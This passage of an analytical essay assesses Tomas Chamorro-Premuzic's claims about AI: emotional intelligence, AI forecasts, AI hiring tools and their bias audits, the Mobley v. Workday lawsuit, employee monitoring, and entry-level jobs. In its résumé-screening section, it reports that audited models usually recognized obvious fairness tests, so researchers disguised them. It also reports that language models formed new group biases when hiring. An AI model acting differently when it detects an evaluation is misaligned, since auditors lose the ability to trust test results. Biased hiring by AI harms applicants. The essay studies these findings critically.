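His own teaching suggests a remedy. He told Quartz that while many colleagues were banning ChatGPT, he required students to use it and write about what it gets wrong about Freud. This seems a good assignment because students have to learn something about Freud to find the mistakes, though it only works if the chatbot makes mistakes they can find.

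### Three human talents

In the May 2023 Harvard Business Review article *3 Superhuman Talents AI will not replace*, Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar recommend cultivating curiosity, humility and emotional intelligence. They advise young workers to give routine tasks to AI, ask colleagues for frank feedback and think about teammates before giving an opinion. They concede that AI will win the "IQ race," but say EQ will remain "uniquely human, even if AI learns to fake empathy."

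This is hard to fault as career advice, since all three talents were useful before AI, but it is less convincing as a claim about what machines can't do. Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar say that AI can't practice humility, but they also tell readers to copy how well it accepts feedback. Chamorro-Premuzic had joked to the World Economic Forum that ChatGPT seems very self-aware when it says it has no self-awareness. When people objected that AI isn't creative, funny or empathetic, he answered that most humans aren't either.

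His list has changed since then. The China Daily article lists the human advantages as critical thinking, creativity, social influence and ethical reasoning. Social influence overlaps with emotional intelligence, but critical thinking looks much more like part of the IQ race he had already conceded to AI. He told Quartz that expertise was "the first human differentiator," but by 2026 he was arguing that leaders add value elsewhere when technical expertise is widely accessible.

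### Empathy

The claim that EQ is uniquely human could mean that AI can't perform the skill, that AI doesn't feel anything, or that people want empathy from a human. The evidence differs for each.

AI can already do much of what emotional intelligence tests measure. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the original validation studies. Choosing the best response to an angry colleague from a list is easier than staying calm with that colleague, but this is a weakness of the tests for people too. AI can also help people improve. Fan describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practiced empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard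 deviation, a large effect, which suggests that the skill is not beyond AI.

None of this shows that AI feels anything, and Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar are probably assuming it doesn't when they say AI would be faking empathy. But EQ is by definition an ability, and someone can have it without sharing the other person's feelings, as a good negotiator might. Part of the definition does concern managing one's own emotions, which a system without emotions can't do. So AI's lack of feeling may be a good reason to say its empathy isn't real, but it doesn't make AI any worse at comforting someone.

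People's preference for empathy from a human is the best support for his position. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written responses to their own emotional experiences. People rated the responses as more empathic and supportive when these were labeled as human-written. Even suspecting that the human had used AI lowered the ratings.

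People don't always rate human empathy higher, though. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht asked people to compare responses to other people's experiences. Participants preferred the AI's responses to those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew which came from the AI. They were judging responses meant for someone else, whereas the people in Rubin's studies received the responses themselves, and it may matter more to a recipient that someone cared enough to write. If so, the human advantage depends on who is speaking, and a manager who has a chatbot write a condolence message loses that advantage.

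### The 2023 forecast

In the spring 2023 interview, the World Economic Forum also asked Chamorro-Premuzic where generative AI was heading. He joked that he preferred to predict things 50 years away, when nobody would be around to check. He thought the technology was overhyped because it combined things that already existed. He also thought its accuracy probably had a ceiling, and he did not expect it to become artificial general intelligence.

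AI models have not hit the ceiling. METR, an organization that evaluates them, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put this "time horizon" at about an hour for the best public model in March 2025. It has kept doubling every few months since then and is now many hours.

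These figures measure task length rather than accuracy, but the two are connected. Suppose a ten-hour task consists of ten one-hour stages, and the model has to get every one right. To finish half of such tasks, it must succeed at each stage about 93 percent of the time (0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5). A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at such a stage only half the time. Real tasks are messier, and a model can go back and fix its mistakes, but it's hard to see how horizons could grow this much without a big improvement in accuracy.

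METR's tasks are mostly software, so they don't settle whether AI has become generally intelligent, and "overhyped" is too vague to check. But his reason for expecting a ceiling was weak, since combining familiar things can still produce something new. He gave better advice earlier in the same interview, when he told people pointing out ChatGPT's inaccuracies to remember that this was only version 4 and to imagine version 14.

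Much of his argument does not depend on the forecast. Students lose practice when a chatbot does their work, no matter how good the chatbot is, and a better one is more tempting to use. People may still want sympathy from a person even if a machine words it better.

His claims for human expertise and judgment are more vulnerable to improvements in AI. In the China Daily article, he says judgment becomes more important as AI becomes more capable, partly because somebody has to tell insight from "plausible nonsense." That holds as long as the nonsense is common and obvious enough for people to catch. If an AI gets 99 out of 100 decisions right and a manager overrules five of them, at least four of those five were right. Judgment about what an organization should try to do is less vulnerable, because greater accuracy doesn't settle whose goals to pursue.

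## AI in hiring, entry-level jobs and leadership

Chamorro-Premuzic has much less faith in human judgment when managers use it to choose people. He thinks so many leaders are incompetent men because managers mistake confidence for competence and prefer charisma to humility. In Fast Company Middle East's *Is AI bad for diversity?*, he and Katarina Berg, Spotify's head of human resources, therefore argue that AI "only needs to be better than what we have today."

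His confidence that AI will reduce bias in hiring has varied. In *Will AI Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring?* (2020), which Harvard Business Review first published in 2019, he called it "safe to assume" that automating unstructured interviews would reduce bias. He is more cautious in his January 2026 Fast Company column. According to Briefly's summary, *The surprising ways AI could reduce bias at work*, he argues that AI will never be free of bias but can sometimes be less biased than people.

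Comparing AI with real managers is fairer than comparing it with perfection. But shared mistakes matter as well as average bias, because many employers may use the same software. If ten managers each have a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1 percent. If all ten use one program that has the same 50 percent chance of error and gives them all the same answer, the chance is 50 percent.

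### How a model copies old preferences

Chamorro-Premuzic accepts that a model trained to imitate biased managers will copy their bias and may make it worse. Take a company with 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, where managers have promoted 30 of the men and 15 of the women. A developer deletes the gender column and trains a model to predict promotion. The model can still use anything in the records that differs between men and women, such as career breaks, and may end up giving a typical man a score of 30 percent and a typical woman 15. If the company then promotes the 20 people with the highest scores, it could promote only men, although its managers had promoted one woman for every two men. (A real model would also know something about individual ability, which would soften this.)

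In a similar case, Amazon trained a recruiting model on a decade of its own hiring, and the model marked down résumés that mentioned all-women colleges, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. Making AI "truly blind to gender", as Chamorro-Premuzic claims it can be, therefore requires more than hiding the applicant's gender.

His remedy is to train the model on what people contribute to the organization instead of what their bosses think of them. This is sensible but difficult. He and Berg admit that many employees are recorded as high performers only because their managers called them that. They suggest using sales, profits, productivity and staff turnover, but sales also depend on who was given the best accounts, and a company never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

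Even accurate performance data can mislead a model if there isn't much of it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models choose workers from invented ethnic groups that did not differ in ability. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the models filled 40 positions, and chance determined whether each hire did well. After learning that one person had failed as a doctor, a model would avoid hiring anyone else from that person's group as a doctor and make them janitors instead. The models scored 65 percent higher than human participants on a measure of how strongly they sorted the groups into different jobs, and newer models showed a stronger tendency to do this. An employer with thousands of past hires would have less of this problem, but it might be severe for an AI agent that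 learns as it goes.

### Personality from Facebook likes

Chamorro-Premuzic also claims that AI can judge people's personality better than their friends can. This almost certainly comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and they trained a model to predict the scores from Facebook likes. Averaged across five traits, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Friends' ratings on a short questionnaire had a correlation of 0.49. The model needed about ten likes to be more accurate than a colleague, and about 300 to be more accurate than a husband or wife.

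"Accurate" mostly means agreeing with what people say about themselves. If a man wrongly believes he is easy to get along with, a friend who knows better is scored as less accurate for saying so. The model, unlike the friends, had also learned from thousands of examples how to predict answers to this questionnaire. Youyou and colleagues found that the model predicted some other things better than friends did, including drug use, but job performance was not among them. The study supports the idea that digital traces reveal personality, but it doesn't show that employers should use them to choose people.

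### AI interviewers

Chamorro-Premuzic has a financial interest in AI hiring, so evidence from other people should count for more than his assurances. The largest experiment is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment firm received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

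Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still employed a month later, so the recruiters don't seem to have simply become less selective. The 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in new hires' productivity. In a survey, 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by a human. When applicants had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI.

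These results fit Chamorro-Premuzic's view that standardized interviews are better, but the study didn't test whether AI should do the judging. Recruiters scored their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, which could have affected the scores. Jabarian later took an unpaid advisory post at the firm. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

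In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. In shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic people, was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be employed, and at what level, a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on the applicant's first answer.

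This is the best evidence for Chamorro-Premuzic's position, but it has a limitation he should recognize. Getting hired and promoted depends on other managers' opinions, so career success is not the same as performance. However, if those managers were biased against women, that bias would have made it harder for a tool that favored women to predict their careers, which makes the result more impressive.

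Most applicants had to record their interview answers without an interviewer, which cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview. Women were 5 points less likely than men to finish. If 42 of 100 men and 37 of 100 women finish, the share of women falls from 50 percent to about 47, a smaller change than the one from AI scoring. An employer could also avoid this drop by having the AI score live interviews.

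Applicants also dropped out in Aka and Palikot's *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), where 75 percent of those invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of AI interviews passed the final human interview more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be due to chance.

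### Résumé screening

Many employers use AI earlier in hiring, to decide which applications a recruiter will read. Researchers test language models for this kind of work by giving them identical résumés under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 résumé pairs each. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. The gender results followed the same pattern, with most of the later models favoring women.

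Some of these models are already better than employers by Chamorro-Premuzic's standard. Llama-3.1-8B is not, because its gap is almost twice as large as the human gap and runs in the opposite direction.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer AI models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found no racial gap that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being listed first among four candidates helped at least as much as belonging to any racial group. The models usually recognized an obvious fairness test, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their tests by varying the candidates' quality.

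Neither audit would detect what went wrong at Amazon. When the two résumés differ only in the name, both list the same college and the same career break, so a model that penalizes career breaks treats them equally. It could still reject more women in practice if more women than men have taken breaks. This is adverse impact, in which a selection method passes one group at a markedly lower rate than another. An employer can find it only by comparing the groups' pass rates.

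### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, the main US lawsuit over AI in hiring, centers on adverse impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023 after employers that used its tools rejected him more than 100 times. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, the mechanism Chamorro-Premuzic warns about. Workday denies this. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the adverse impact claim proceed. As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" to which employers had delegated some screening.

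In June 2026 the judge also let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law and a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In September the plaintiffs asked her to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

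Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This second argument is weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, so over nine in ten applications failed. Most applications would fail whether or not a tool halved their chances, so only a comparison of success rates could reveal its effect.

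### Reading workers' messages

Chamorro-Premuzic would also use AI on current employees. He and Berg suggest that software could check whether colleagues use harsher language in messages to minority employees, use email metadata to identify who is excluded from important networks, and measure whose emails wait longest for a reply. He also favors giving workers feedback based on such records.

This is hard to reconcile with his complaint in *I, Human* about companies that predict behavior for profit. Employees who know that software is timing their replies will probably start replying in ways that improve their numbers. He would answer that the purpose is different, and that employers should do this only if they are transparent about what they collect and workers opt in and benefit.

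The second condition is the weakest. Workers may worry about what the boss will think if they refuse, so European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data. Email also involves at least two people. If a random half of the staff opt in, both people have agreed in only about a quarter of the pairs, so the software must either ignore most relationships or read messages from people who didn't opt in.

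Monitoring that benefits workers now can also be used for something else later. Tech Brew reports that Meta employees have sued the company, alleging that it scored productivity from keystrokes and other computer activity and relied on the scores when choosing whom to lay off. They say this disproportionately affected people on medical or parental leave. An outside provider that showed the results only to the worker would meet Chamorro-Premuzic's conditions much better. Companies like the ones he has worked for could also sell such a service.

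### Entry-level jobs

In 2023 Chamorro-Premuzic expected AI to create more jobs than it replaced. By September 2025 he was worried about people starting their careers, a concern he and Amy Edmondson, who studies leadership and failure at Harvard Business School, explained in Harvard Business Review. The article was reprinted as *The Perils of Using AI to Replace Entry-Level Jobs* (2026). His emphasis has changed, but the two views are compatible, since total employment can grow while beginners lose out.

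Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic give four reasons to keep entry-level jobs:

- They train future managers and experts, who need to have handled complaints and routine work themselves.
- Junior employees notice problems and suggest fixes that people used to the old ways miss.
- Young people bring energy and different views to a company's culture.
- Large numbers of young adults without work can lead to alienation, unrest and crime.

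But a company doesn't get all of these benefits. It pays for a junior analyst's training, and the analyst may then leave for a competitor. It also bears almost none of the harm from social unrest. Each company may do better by cutting its own entry-level jobs and hiring people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, nobody will train junior staff. The cuts may thus be rational for a single company, although Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic call them short-sighted. That would be a reason for governments or whole industries to share the cost of training.

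Their plan for redesigning entry-level jobs also has four steps. Employers should first change the tasks, so that a junior accountant looks for fraud and anomalies while AI reconciles the transactions. They should then build skills that complement AI, as banks do when they have junior analysts critique an AI-written report and defend their criticisms to senior colleagues. Third, they should reorganize the work around the new tasks and skills, for example by letting AI summarize market research while junior consultants attend workshops and interviews. Finally, they should treat the job as a way to develop people, with room for difficulty and failure.

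The banking exercise is good because the analyst has to understand the report to criticize it. The accounting example is less convincing because someone who has never reconciled accounts may not recognize an anomaly, and the software developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less when AI helped them. The plan also depends on people keeping the harder tasks. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic would steer junior engineers toward debugging and system design, but AI models are quickly getting better at long software tasks.

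To show why judgment matters, they cite a study in Science. They say it found that generative AI can raise output by as much as 40 percent in text-based tasks, but that novices who accept its suggestions uncritically do worse than those who reason for themselves. They probably mean *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which found something different. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. The weaker writers gained the most, and the study did not compare critical and uncritical novices.

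The warning seems closer to the findings of an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI improved the consultants' work by about 40 percent on tasks that suited it, but made them more likely to get the wrong answer on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. That supports teaching people to check AI's work, though the consultants were not novices in the usual sense.

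### The payroll evidence

The Stanford study they cite, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. In the November update, the fall was 16 percent. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and the losses were concentrated where AI mostly automates work instead of assisting with it.

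Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same company, which controls for anything that affects all of a company's jobs equally. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms. But a company short of money may cut junior programmers before junior caretakers for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing jobs within a company can't rule that out.

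The main challenge came in October 2025, when the Budget Lab at Yale and researchers at Brookings found that the overall mix of US occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are such a small part of the labor force that a 16 percent fall among them would hardly show in the national figures. Together, the two studies fit Chamorro-Premuzic's later position fairly well: there was no general loss of jobs by 2025, but a worrying sign among beginners.

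### Weak leaders

He is less worried about leaders. In 2026 he argued that AI will expose weak leaders rather than replace them. Leaders who can no longer get by on expertise have to rely on judgment and the ability to win people's support. This follows from his older complaint that companies promote people who merely seem competent.

AI could easily help weak leaders instead of exposing them, at least for a while. A muddled strategy memo used to suggest that its author was muddled, but now a chatbot can tidy it up. If weak leaders got their jobs by sounding confident, a tool that writes confident prose should help them. Exposing them would require measuring what they contribute, which is harder than measuring what a salesperson contributes, because a chief executive's decisions take years to play out and luck strongly affects the results.

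Chamorro-Premuzic's employer, Russell Reynolds, benefits if clients believe that AI makes choosing leaders more important, but he may still be right. A study could test this by following companies that adopted AI early and late to see whether the early adopters became quicker to remove leaders whose teams were doing badly.
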